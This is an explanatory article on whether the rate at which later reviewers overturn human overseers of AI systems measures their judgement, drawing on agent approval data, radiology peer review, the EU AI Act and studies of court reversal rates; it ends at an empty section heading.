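# Scoring human overseers of AI by how often later review overturns them

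## What does it mean to score a human overseer of AI by how often they are overturned?

Many organisations appoint people to check the AI systems they use. Such a person, the *overseer*, reviews what a system has produced or is about to do, and can approve it, reject it or escalate it to someone else. Some of the overseer's decisions then go to a second person or a panel, the *later reviewer*, who can replace them. The *overturn rate* is the share of an overseer's reviewed decisions that later reviewers replace. It is easy to compute wherever such reviews already take place, and it seems to measure how good the overseer's judgement is. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have asked for decades whether the same quantity, called the *reversal rate*, really measures how good a judge is.

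### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system to a sufficient degree. The paper describes a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, and intervene if necessary, for example by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case up. Oversight can also have layers, as in one of the paper's examples, where an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, radiologists act on the marks, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions.

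With AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, a person can check an action before the agent takes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this *runtime approval*. The agent pauses until a person answers, and some products let that person edit the proposed action as well as approve or reject it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, give the example of a loan-origination agent. It pulls an applicant's credit record, verifies income and location, and fills in the application, but stops before each write to the bank's systems. A person approves every material action and sees which resource the action will affect.

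Suppose a bank runs this agent and its overseer works through a queue of proposed writes. One of the writes would record an applicant's monthly income as 4,200. The overseer compares the figure with the payslips and approves or blocks the write. A week later, a senior reviewer checks some of these decisions against the same files and upholds or overturns each one. If the reviewer overturns an approval, the bank has to undo a write that has already gone through. If the reviewer overturns a block, the write goes through a week late.

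### Overturn rate and override rate

Say the agent proposes 1,000 writes in a month, and the counts come out like this:

| | Overseer approved | Overseer blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed writes | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Senior reviewer re-examined | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Senior reviewer replaced | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The *override rate* is the share of the AI system's outputs that the overseer rejects or changes, here 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The overturn rate, which measures how often the senior reviewer reverses the overseer, is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Neither rate determines the other. For example, an overseer who approves everything has an override rate of zero but could have any overturn rate.

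The 10% also combines two very different rates. The senior reviewer replaced about 3% of the approvals they reviewed and 20% of the blocks, and they reviewed a third of all blocks but only a thirtieth of all approvals. Nobody re-examined the other 950 decisions. If the reviewed decisions differ from the rest, the score suffers from a *selection effect*.

Override rates are easy to find because software logs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of a coding agent rejected 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes the 3% as a sign that many users click through without reading, though it grants that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. A careful overseer of a good agent and a careless overseer of a bad one could both reject 3% of proposals, so the rate can't distinguish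 them unless we also know how many of the proposals were bad.

### The two errors

An overseer can approve a bad action or block a sound one. Suppose that 50 of the bank's 1,000 proposed writes are bad and that two overseers each see all of them. The first blocks 40 of the bad writes and 20 of the sound ones. The second blocks 5 of the bad writes and 55 of the sound ones. Both have an override rate of 6%, but the first makes 30 errors and the second makes 100.

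The same thing in symbols: let *p* be the share of proposals that are bad, *a* the share of bad proposals that the overseer approves, and *b* the share of sound proposals that the overseer blocks. Then

override rate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

error rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The overturn rate is meant to estimate the second line. It would equal the error rate if the later reviewer re-examined every decision and was always right. Then the first overseer would score 3% and the second 10%, and the bank would learn something it could not learn from the override rate.

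Wrong approvals can be very common. Anthropic had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt partway through each session. This is a *seeded error*, a known mistake planted among real items to test whether the person catches it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it, which puts *a* at about 0.86. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. A trained loan officer may do much better.

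The score must also count wrong blocks, or an overseer who blocked everything would score best. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how many of an agent's overreaching actions went ahead and how many of the actions required by the task were completed. Completion stayed high under all three permission designs, so the problem was wrong approvals. When users wrote their own rules beforehand, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Users had approved 133 of them when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

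The two errors trade off against each other. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a *signal detection* task, in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence of a problem is strong enough to act on. The overseer's errors depend both on their skill at telling bad writes from sound ones and on how much evidence they require before blocking. An overseer who starts requiring less evidence will approve fewer bad writes and block more sound ones, without becoming any more skilled.

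How readily an overseer should intervene depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and people disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that correcting an AI system too often is expensive for the organisation using it and may violate the rights of the person whose case is being decided. They also suggest that European law may be designed to tolerate this error more readily than correcting too rarely. A plain overturn rate counts both errors equally, so accepting an inflated income that gets someone a loan they cannot repay weighs the same as holding up a correct postcode for a week.

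### Reliability and validity

A score is *reliable* to the extent that repeating the measurement gives the same result. For the overturn rate, this means that two senior reviewers given the same decision reach the same verdict. A score is *valid* to the extent that it tracks what it is meant to measure, which here is the correctness of the overseer's judgement.

Poor reliability reduces validity because an overseer's score then depends partly on which reviewer picked up the file. But scores can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the bank's manual wrongly excludes income from a second job. Senior reviewers who follow it will agree with one another almost perfectly, and they will overturn every overseer who correctly counts that income. Measuring agreement among reviewers would not reveal these *false reversals*, in which a correct decision is overturned.

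Testing validity requires a right answer that doesn't come from the reviewer. Some decisions have one, such as whether the income on a form matches the payslips, but many don't. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example, also used earlier by Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The provider of a recruitment system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. The employer may still judge the process fair, and EU non-discrimination law has so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on such ratios. If an overseer stopped the process and a later reviewer restarted it, no one could tell from the numbers which of them had erred.

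### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't settle how to measure an overseer. It divides the duty between *providers*, who develop a system, and *deployers*, who use it.

Providers' duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be in a position to

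- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it misbehaves;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

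Neither article says how to measure an overseer's performance or gives an error rate, overturn rate or pass mark. The closest they come is the word "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this word makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider who warns overseers about automation bias must also find out whether the warning worked. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), understands effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. That test is demanding, and it leaves open how to apply it to an individual overseer.

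Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that systems include a "forced error mode" to test how much their users trust them. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that researchers at a 2025 seminar proposed measuring whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs, how long they take to resolve a problem, whether they follow protocol, and how well they know the system and the field. The proposed measures did not include how often overseers were later overturned. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, say a key difficulty is choosing between simple checklists, which may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. An overturn rate is appealing here because it is based on real decisions and needs no experiment.

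The duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for those that fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's loan agent could well belong to the earlier group. The amendment's preamble cites delays in preparing the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on both articles, so an official measure may still come.

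### Appeals, and why courts are the closest comparison

A party who loses in court can often *appeal*, or ask a higher court to review the decision. The higher court usually works from the written record and does not hear the witnesses again. It can affirm the decision, *reverse* it, or *remand* the case, which means sending it back to the first court to decide again. Statistics often count remands together with reversals, even though the first court may reach the same result the second time.

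US federal appeal courts generally judge questions of law afresh, but they leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone unless these are clearly wrong, and discretionary choices alone unless the judge went beyond what was reasonable. Affirming a decision under this *deferential review* of facts and discretion means that the higher court found it acceptable, not necessarily correct. The bank's senior reviewer must also choose how much to defer. For the same work, replacing every decision the reviewer would have made differently will produce a higher overturn rate than replacing only those that no careful overseer could have made.

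Courts are the best-studied comparison, mainly because of their records. The first decision and its review are usually in writing, often public and signed by named judges, and the records go back generations. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so researchers can compare judges who faced similar work. Researchers also use these records to study how judges behave when their decisions can be reviewed, and three terms from that research recur. *Reversal aversion* is a decision-maker's wish to avoid reversals, apart from the wish to be right. *Strategic conformity* is deciding the way the later reviewer probably will, against one's own judgement. *Chilling* is giving up independent judgement, or avoiding decisions, for fear of the consequences of a reversal.

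Courts mostly lack an independent answer against which to check a ruling. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. Researchers can therefore count a judge's reversals exactly without knowing how many of them were mistaken. In radiology, by contrast, a biopsy or a later scan can sometimes establish which of two readers was right.

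## When a later reviewer disagrees, who is more likely to be right?

### The case for the score

Later reviewers often have advantages over the overseer. At the bank, the overseer might have two minutes for each proposed write, while the senior reviewer might have an hour, more experience, and a reply from the applicant's employer that arrived in the meantime. If such reviewers are usually right when they disagree with an overseer, an overseer they often overturn is probably making a lot of mistakes.

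Some direct evidence comes from radiology, where hospitals sometimes ask their own specialists to reread scans that another institution has already reported on. *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* compares the two readings for 2,326 examinations of muscles, bones and joints, and finds clinically important differences in 610 of them (26%). For 407 examinations with serious differences, pathology reports later settled the diagnosis. The specialists were right in 334 of these (82%).

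Economists also have a theoretical reason to expect reversals to track mistakes. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that litigants have information about whether a court got their case wrong. If those with good grounds appeal and the rest don't, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing only a small share of cases. This may cost less than making every trial more careful.

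According to Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996), litigants appeal only against errors if an appeal is worth its cost to those who have suffered an error and to no one else. Suppose an appeal is worth $30,000 on average after an error and $5,000 otherwise. If appealing costs $10,000, only the victims of errors will appeal. If it costs $2,000, every loser will appeal, but adding a court fee of $8,000 would again deter those who suffered no error.

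The higher court must still recognise mistakes. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) assumes that it does. In the basic model, the appeal court replaces any decision that is not socially best with the one that is. Shavell adds that if the court has different aims, the analysis applies to those aims instead.

A practical argument for the score is that the data already exist. James Daily, a legal data scientist, assembled 252,703 appeal outcomes for 877 US federal trial judges from a commercial database.

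Researchers often treat reversal rates as an objective measure of judges' performance. *Does Judicial Selection Affect Judicial Performance?* (Vakilifathi and Kousser, 2020) uses them to compare three ways of choosing trial judges in Arizona: election, appointment by the governor alone, and *merit selection*, in which the governor picks from a commission's shortlist. The study covers the outcomes of 2,919 appeals against decisions by 176 judges.

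| How the judge was chosen | Appeals | Upheld | Reversed in part | Fully reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit selection | 2,190 | 80.7% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Governor alone | 358 | 88.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Election | 371 | 87.3% | 7.3% | 5.4% |

The appeal courts were 4.6 percentage points more likely to uphold an elected judge than a merit-selected one, after adjustment for the type and year of the case and the judge's sex, law school and experience. The difference remained after adjustment for county workloads, demographics and unemployment. Vakilifathi and Kousser conclude that elected judges outperform merit-selected ones on this metric. They grant that the metric may be imperfect, and also describe it as showing how far a judge's colleagues agree with the judge. Agreement is a good guide to performance only if the colleagues are usually right.

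### What goes into an overturn rate

Let *e* be the overseer's error rate among the decisions that reach the reviewer. Let *s* be the chance that the reviewer overturns a wrong decision, and *f* the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one. A share *e* of the reviewed decisions are wrong, and the reviewer overturns a fraction *s* of those. The remaining share, 1 − *e*, are right, and the reviewer overturns a fraction *f* of those. Adding the two gives the overturn rate, *R*:

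*R* = *e* · *s* + (1 − *e*) · *f*

Suppose Ana, an overseer at the bank, gets 5% of her decisions wrong, and the reviewers overturn 60% of wrong decisions and 4% of right ones. Out of 1,000 reviewed decisions, 50 are wrong, and the reviewers overturn 30 of them. The other 950 are right, and the reviewers overturn 38 of them. Ana's overturn rate is 6.8%, not far from her true error rate. But 38 of the 68 overturned decisions, or 56%, were right.

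So when these reviewers disagree with Ana, she is more likely to be right than they are. This is true even though they uphold 96% of her right decisions and catch most of her errors. Her right decisions outnumber her wrong ones by 19 to 1, so by overturning just 4% of the right ones, the reviewers overturn more right decisions than wrong ones. For most of the overturned decisions to be wrong, the reviewers would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and they are only 15 times as likely.

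With the same reviewers, overseers with other error rates would score as follows:

| Overseer's error rate | Overturn rate | Share of overturned decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 87% |
| 5% | 6.8% | 56% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 38% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 21% |

The better the overseer, the less likely the reviewer is to be right when they disagree. This may partly explain why the specialists in the musculoskeletal study did so well. If they were right in 82% of all 610 important disagreements, and not just in those that pathology settled, then at least 21% of the original readings contained an important error. Specialists reviewing a more accurate group of readers would probably be right less often when they disagreed.

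Even so, the overturn rates in the table rise in step with the error rates. The formula can also be written as

*R* = *f* + *e* · (*s* − *f*)

which shows that reviewers don't have to be infallible for the score to be useful. They only have to overturn wrong decisions more often than right ones, and to do so at the same rates for every overseer. With enough reviewed decisions, the score would then rank overseers correctly. A bank that knew *s* and *f* could even work backwards from the score to the error rate. This is the best argument for using overturn rates, and it depends heavily on *s* and *f* being the same for everyone.

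### Shared blind spots

Suppose that Ben, another overseer, gets 10% of his decisions wrong, twice as many as Ana. Ben trained under the senior reviewers and overlooks the same things as they do. For instance, they all check the amounts on payslips but not the dates, so they all accept payslips that are two years old. The reviewers overturn only 20% of Ben's wrong decisions, and 4% of his right ones, as with Ana. His overturn rate is

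0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 5.6%

and he looks better than Ana. Out of 1,000 reviewed decisions, 80 of Ben's errors stand, compared with 20 of Ana's. If the bank assumed that its reviewers catch 60% of everyone's errors and worked backwards, it would put Ben's error rate at 2.9%.

Reviewing more decisions would not correct this. It would only make the bank more confident that Ben's overturn rate is 5.6% and Ana's is 6.8%. Adding reviewers would help only if the new ones noticed things the others miss.

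Vakilifathi and Kousser consider a similar problem in Arizona, where all the appeal judges came to office through merit selection. These judges reversed merit-selected trial judges more often than elected ones, so leniency toward trial judges with a similar approach to the law can't explain the result. Elected judges' errors may still be harder to spot for some other reason. Vakilifathi and Kousser suggest that elected judges aim for low reversal rates to impress voters, which a judge could do without getting any more cases right.

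The score can also change with the number of reviewers. Halberstam (2015), in *Trial and Error*, studied more than 20,000 decisions by the highest courts of US states, which have five, seven or nine judges. Courts with five judges reversed 28% of the decisions they reviewed. The rate was 3 to 4 percentage points higher on courts with seven judges, and another 9 to 10 points higher on courts with nine. Some courts hear certain cases with only some of their judges, and in about 5,000 such decisions each extra judge raised the chance of a reversal by 2 points.

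Halberstam explains the pattern with an equation like the one above, but uses a single figure for reviewers' accuracy on both right and wrong decisions. Suppose 20% of the reviewed decisions are wrong. Reviewers who judge 90% of decisions correctly will overturn 26% of them, and reviewers who judge only 80% correctly will overturn 32%. The less accurate reviewers overturn more because most of the decisions they review are right. Halberstam concludes that larger panels make worse decisions.

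That conclusion depends on using a single figure for accuracy. If larger panels caught more errors without making more false reversals, they would also have higher reversal rates. Halberstam looked for signs that larger courts are better at picking out wrong decisions to review, and found only marginal support. Either way, a lower court's reversal rate depends partly on how many judges review its work. Halberstam also points out that studies of reversals often assume that the reviewing court cannot make mistakes.

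### How far reviewers agree with one another

An organisation can check whether its reviewers agree even when nobody knows the right answer. If two reviewers reach opposite verdicts on a decision that has a right answer, one of them is wrong.

The percentage of cases on which they agree is misleading, because people who uphold most decisions will often agree by chance. Statisticians therefore use *kappa*, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance:

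κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two senior reviewers at the bank look at the same files and each overturns 10% of the decisions. If they chose at random at that rate, they would both uphold 81% and both overturn 1%, and so agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 85.6%, kappa is (85.6 − 82)/(100 − 82), or only 0.20. For every 100 decisions that one reviewer overturns, the other would overturn only 28.

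Bender, Linnau and colleagues (2012), in *Interrater Agreement in the Evaluation of Discrepant Imaging Findings*, found similarly low agreement among radiologists. They tested RADPEER, an American College of Radiology system in which radiologists score one another's readings. They took 25 cases with recorded discrepancies from a hospital database, removed the original reports and radiologists' names, and described each discrepancy to 21 specialists, who scored it. Kappa was 0.11 on the full scale and 0.20 when scores were split only by whether they would trigger further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, the specialists disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy at all.

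All of these cases had already caused a disagreement, so radiologists would probably agree more often on an ordinary batch of scans. In the musculoskeletal study, the second-opinion consultants scored the discrepancies very consistently (kappa 0.93). An organisation would have to test its own reviewers to know which of these results they are closer to.

Reviewers may also fail to report errors they notice. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018) describes a department of 40 radiologists at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts that used RADPEER scoring and reported discrepancies in only 1% of cases. Jennifer Broder, who was in charge of quality there, didn't believe the figure because she kept finding mistakes of her own that no colleague had pointed out. She said some reviewers skipped cases with serious errors to avoid giving a colleague a bad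 score. After the department stopped scoring, it reported far more discrepancies. In the formula, *s* was very low. A department with a true error rate of 5% would have an overturn rate of 1% if its reviewers reported a fifth of the errors and made no false reversals.

Reviewers may also have less time than the argument for the score requires. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, notes that fewer than 10% of US appeals succeed. A busy appeal judge who knew this could uphold nearly every decision and rarely stand out. If judges do this, adding more of them should raise the reversal rate. Howell tested this on more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeal courts and estimated that each extra judgeship raised the rate by 0.5 percentage points. The margin of error ran from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.3, so the data can't show whether extra judges raise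 the rate.

A 2011 study by Huang suggested that federal appeal courts reversed fewer civil decisions after a surge of immigration cases increased their workload. Howell got the same result with Huang's data but not with a different database. If the effect is real, trial judges' reversal rates fell because appeal judges were busier.

### Reversals of black and white judges

If reviewers treat some people's work differently from others', *s* and *f* will also differ from person to person. *Is Justice Really Blind?* (Sen, 2015) compared the reversal rates of 945 white and 109 black federal trial judges from 2000 to 2012. Appeal courts reversed the black judges 2 to 3 percentage points more often. In a separate sample of about 1,700 published appeal decisions from 1996 to 2002, the gap was about 10 points.

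The larger figure needs some care because published decisions are not typical. *A Study of Appellate Reversals* (Newman, 1992) counted every decision that one federal appeal court made on appeals from trial courts over two years. The court changed the trial court's judgment in 46% of its published opinions but in only 3% of its unpublished ones. Sen uses the 10-point gap to estimate that about 2,800 more of the black judges' decisions would have survived if appeal courts had reversed them at the same rate as white judges' decisions. That is about 20 per judge, but a gap of 2 to 3 points would mean only 4 to 6.

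Because cases were assigned at random, black and white judges in the same district should have had similar cases. The gap remained after Sen adjusted for the judges' districts, appointing presidents, age, sex, law schools, previous jobs and ratings from the American Bar Association. Sen then tested several other explanations.

- Lawyers might appeal more often, or in different kinds of case, when the judge is black. Sen found no significant difference in either.
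- Black judges might be more liberal than white judges appointed by the same president. In support of this, the gap was about 3 points among judges whom Democrats had appointed, and only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant, among those whom Republicans had appointed. But the gap was no wider when conservative panels heard the appeal, as this explanation would predict.
- Black judges might rule differently only on civil rights. The gap was about the same in those cases as in others.
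- Appeal judges might be biased without realising it. Sen checked whether the gap shrank when black judges sat on the appeal panel, but too few panels had more than one black judge to give an answer.

Sen thinks a mixture of causes is most likely, perhaps including bias and differences in ideology that existing measures don't pick up. But Sen also notes that a 2013 book by Epstein, Landes and Posner reported no relationship between reversal rates and whether the judge belonged to a minority.

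Under the formula, the gap would appear if black judges made more errors, if appeal courts overturned more of their correct decisions, or if appeal courts let more of white judges' errors stand. Sen's adjustments make the first explanation less likely but don't exclude it. Anyone who ranked these judges by reversal rate would place the black judges lower on average, without knowing which explanation was true.

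### Overturned decisions that were not mistakes

The formula treats every decision as either right or wrong, but some decisions are right when made and wrong by the time of the review. Daily gives the example of a trial judge who correctly follows a precedent that the appeal court then discards. At the bank, this would happen if the rule on income from second jobs changed after the overseer had applied it. Daily also notes that reversals differ in importance. If an appeal court agrees with everything of substance but slightly changes the damages, researchers will still usually count the case as a partial reversal.

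When reviewers defer more to the original decision, each reversal is better evidence of a mistake, but more mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose the bank tells its reviewers to overturn only clear mistakes, and they now overturn 30% of wrong decisions and 0.5% of right ones. Ana's overturn rate falls from 6.8% to 2.0%, although her work hasn't changed. Only about a quarter of her overturned decisions were actually right, down from more than half, but 35 of her 50 errors now stand, up from 20.

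Jon Newman, an appeal judge who had been a federal trial judge for nearly eight years, began counting reversals after an argument at a judges' workshop. A trial judge there said the reported reversal rate of about 14% showed that something was seriously wrong with either the trial judges or the appeal judges. Newman replied that no one could judge the quality of either group from that figure. A high rate might well mean that trial judges were doing badly, and a low rate might well mean that appeal judges were doing so. A rate of 14% might mean that both groups were doing well and differed only on close questions.

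Newman then went through 2,025 decisions of his own court, the federal appeal court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It had changed the trial court's judgment in some way in 491 of them, or 24%. In official statistics, the rate was about 12% for reversals and remands combined. Part of the difference arose because the official figures were based on cases and Newman's on opinions, but he could not explain all of it.

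He also sorted the 491 by grounds. In 153, the courts disagreed about the meaning of a written document, usually a federal statute. In 59, the appeal court asked for further findings, and in 58 it ruled that the trial judge should not have decided the case without a trial. It found mistakes in the jury instructions in 14 cases and clearly wrong findings of fact in only 7. Appeal courts defer to trial judges on facts, so the last figure doesn't show that trial judges rarely get them wrong.

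Newman thought most of the 491 reversals involved a point of law on which reasonable judges could differ. He admitted that he was not a neutral observer, since he had taken part in nearly a quarter of the reversals. But if he was right, the reversal rate mostly counted disagreements in which it is hard to say that the trial judge made a mistake.

Other patterns in reversal rates are just as hard to interpret. Daily found that older judges had higher reversal rates, and suggested that they might be making bolder decisions or losing some mental sharpness. An organisation would want to respond very differently to each.

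Some decisions may be worth making even if a reviewer would overturn them. Newman thought that trial judges should decide a few cases without a trial even when the grounds for doing so fell slightly short of the usual standard. The losing side often reads the judge's reasons and gives up, which saves both a trial and an appeal. Sometimes the loser appeals and wins, which raises the judge's reversal rate. Newman suspected that trial judges were taking this risk about as often as they should, but he noted that nobody had counted how many of these decisions the losers had accepted.

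## How does the choice of decisions for review change the score?

Most decisions never reach a later reviewer. The error rate *e* in the formula for the overturn rate covers only those that do, and it can be far above or far below the error rate for all of an overseer's decisions. The gap can also differ between overseers.

In the courts, losing parties choose which decisions to appeal, and some higher courts choose which appeals to hear. The US federal courts of appeals, most of which cover a region called a *circuit*, must accept every appeal against a trial court's final decision. The Supreme Court above them can refuse almost any case. It received 3,856 cases in its 2024 term and heard argument in 73, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). The twelve regional courts of appeals decided 24,318 appeals on their merits in the 2025 financial year.

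Those courts reversed 7.9% of the decisions they reviewed that year, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The Supreme Court has reversed 71.4% of the decisions it has reviewed since 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 – Present)*. Few people would conclude that appeal judges make nine times as many mistakes as trial judges. A party who loses at trial can appeal without anyone's permission, even on weak grounds, but the Supreme Court takes a case only if four justices vote to hear it. As Summers and Newman (2011), in *Towards a Better Measure and Understanding Of U.S. Supreme Court Review*, point out, the justices often do so to correct what they see as a mistake. (This Newman is a Philadelphia lawyer, not the judge who counted his own court's reversals.)

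### Which disputes reach a court

The best-known theory of how disputes are selected, from a 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, concerns the choice between settling and going to trial. Lawyers have applied the same reasoning to appeals. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews the theory and the evidence for it.

Imagine placing every accident claim on a line according to how careless the defendant was. The plaintiff wins every case beyond a certain point, which represents the legal standard. Both sides know where that point is, but they can only estimate where their own case lies. Priest and Klein assume that the two sides settle whenever some deal would suit both of them better than a trial. They therefore go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

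*P*ₚ − *P*ₔ > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

Here *P*ₚ and *P*ₔ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the sum at stake. If a trial costs $30,000, settling costs $10,000 and the claim is for $100,000, the two sides go to trial when their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

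Suppose the two sides' estimates of where the case lies are one standard deviation apart. If the plaintiff places the case at the legal standard, the plaintiff estimates a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff places the case two standard deviations short of the standard, the estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. Trials therefore consist mainly of close cases. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50% as the parties' predictions become more accurate, whatever the legal standard and however strong most claims are.

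Summers and Newman (2012) explain in *The “full” method of measuring the Court’s review of decisions* what this would mean for reversal rates. If a trial judge makes an obvious mistake, such as misdirecting the jury on an important point of law, both sides can see that an appeal would succeed. If they settle on that basis, the mistake never enters the judge's reversal rate. Most appeals that go ahead have uncertain prospects, so it is hard to say whether a reversal rate of 30% or 70% is high or low.

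Something similar could happen at the bank. If an overseer blocks a write after misreading a payslip, the loan officer might phone the overseer and get the block lifted within minutes. The senior reviewer would see only the files on which they could not agree.

This argument conflicts with Shavell's, in which the victims of errors appeal and other losers don't. If Shavell is right, the reviewed decisions contain more errors than the rest. If Priest and Klein are right, many of the plainest errors are missing from them. The studies that Klerman and Lee describe point in different directions:

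- Experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and the others 23% of the time.
- In the thirteenth century, judges began to disregard settlements in private criminal prosecutions and took jury verdicts anyway. Juries convicted 82% of the defendants who had not settled and 37% of those who had.
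- In a set of New York City cases, settlements were almost identical on average to what plaintiffs could expect from a trial, which suggests little or no selection.

Klerman and Lee conclude that disputes that reach trial are usually not typical, but that the evidence for the 50% prediction is weak. The prediction holds only if parties forecast outcomes almost perfectly, in which case nearly all of them would settle. Priest and Klein thought that 99% of US cases settled, but later research puts the figure at about two-thirds.

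Priest and Klein also thought that selection was too strong for anyone to learn about the quality of cases from success rates. One study tested this on employment discrimination claims, theorizing that people bring weaker claims in recessions because they can't find new jobs. Plaintiffs did win less often in recessions, so the success rate carried some information about the quality of cases. Reversal rates probably carry some information too, but that doesn't show how to separate a judge's mistakes from the parties' choices.

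### The dispute over the Ninth Circuit

In February 2017, Donald Trump said he had heard that the Ninth Circuit appeals court was overturned 80% of the time, though he found this hard to believe. *Success rates of appeals to the Supreme Court by Circuit* (freerangestats.info, 2017) checks the figure against data for 1999 to 2008. The Supreme Court overturned 80% of the Ninth Circuit cases it heard, but it heard only 175 of the 114,199 cases the Ninth Circuit decided, so it overturned 0.12% of the Ninth Circuit's decisions.

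The blog argues that the smaller figure is the reasonable measure of the court's performance. But that figure treats all 114,024 decisions that the Supreme Court did not hear as if they were correct. The Supreme Court refuses cases for many reasons, and its rules reserve review for important questions, especially those on which lower courts disagree. Even if the Supreme Court is never wrong, we know only that about 140 of the Ninth Circuit's decisions were wrong and about 35 were right, so the Ninth Circuit's error rate could be anything from 0.12% to 99.97%.

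The choice of denominator can also change the ranking. Courthouse News quotes written testimony by the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick that the Ninth Circuit had been the most reversed circuit for 20 years, "and it isn't even close". It also cites figures from the fact-checker PolitiFact that rank two courts above the Ninth Circuit for 2010–15, when the Supreme Court reversed 79% of the Ninth Circuit cases it heard and 87% of those from the Sixth.

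These claims can both be true because PolitiFact divided reversals by the number of cases the Supreme Court heard, whereas Fitzpatrick, in *Is the 5th Circuit too extreme for the Supreme Court yet?*, divides them by the number of appeals each circuit decided. Fitzpatrick argues that the share of cases lost is a poor measure, partly because the Supreme Court takes some cases to correct errors and others to settle disagreements between circuits. The Court also hears so few cases from each circuit that a little bad luck can make a circuit's record for the year look much worse. According to Ballotpedia, the Ninth Circuit lost all 12 of its cases in the 2021 term and 5 of 10 in the 2023 term.

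Fitzpatrick's rate still depends on selection, because it is the chance that the Supreme Court takes a case multiplied by the chance that it then reverses. Both probably rise when the justices disagree with a circuit's approach to the law. In *Supreme Court Reversals of the Ninth Circuit*, Scott analysed how often the Supreme Court reversed each of twelve circuits per term from 1980 to 2002. The further a circuit's median judge was from the median justice on a liberal–conservative scale, the more reversals the circuit had. Circuits with more judges did not have more reversals after adjustment for caseload and ideology. More recently, Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, told Bloomberg Law that many of the Ninth Circuit's reversals were in immigration cases, where it was more progressive than the Supreme Court.

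Scott suggests that a weaker internal check led to some of the Ninth Circuit's reversals that ideology didn't explain. Appeals usually go to three judges, and in other circuits all the active judges can then rehear a case together and correct a mistake before the Supreme Court sees it. Since 1980 the Ninth Circuit has used a smaller group for this, usually eleven judges. Scott estimates that the change added about ten reversals per term. The estimate comes from comparing one court before and after 1980, so other changes could be responsible. Even so, an organisation that compares teams of overseers should know which teams correct their own mistakes before the later review.

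### Counting decisions that the Supreme Court did not hear

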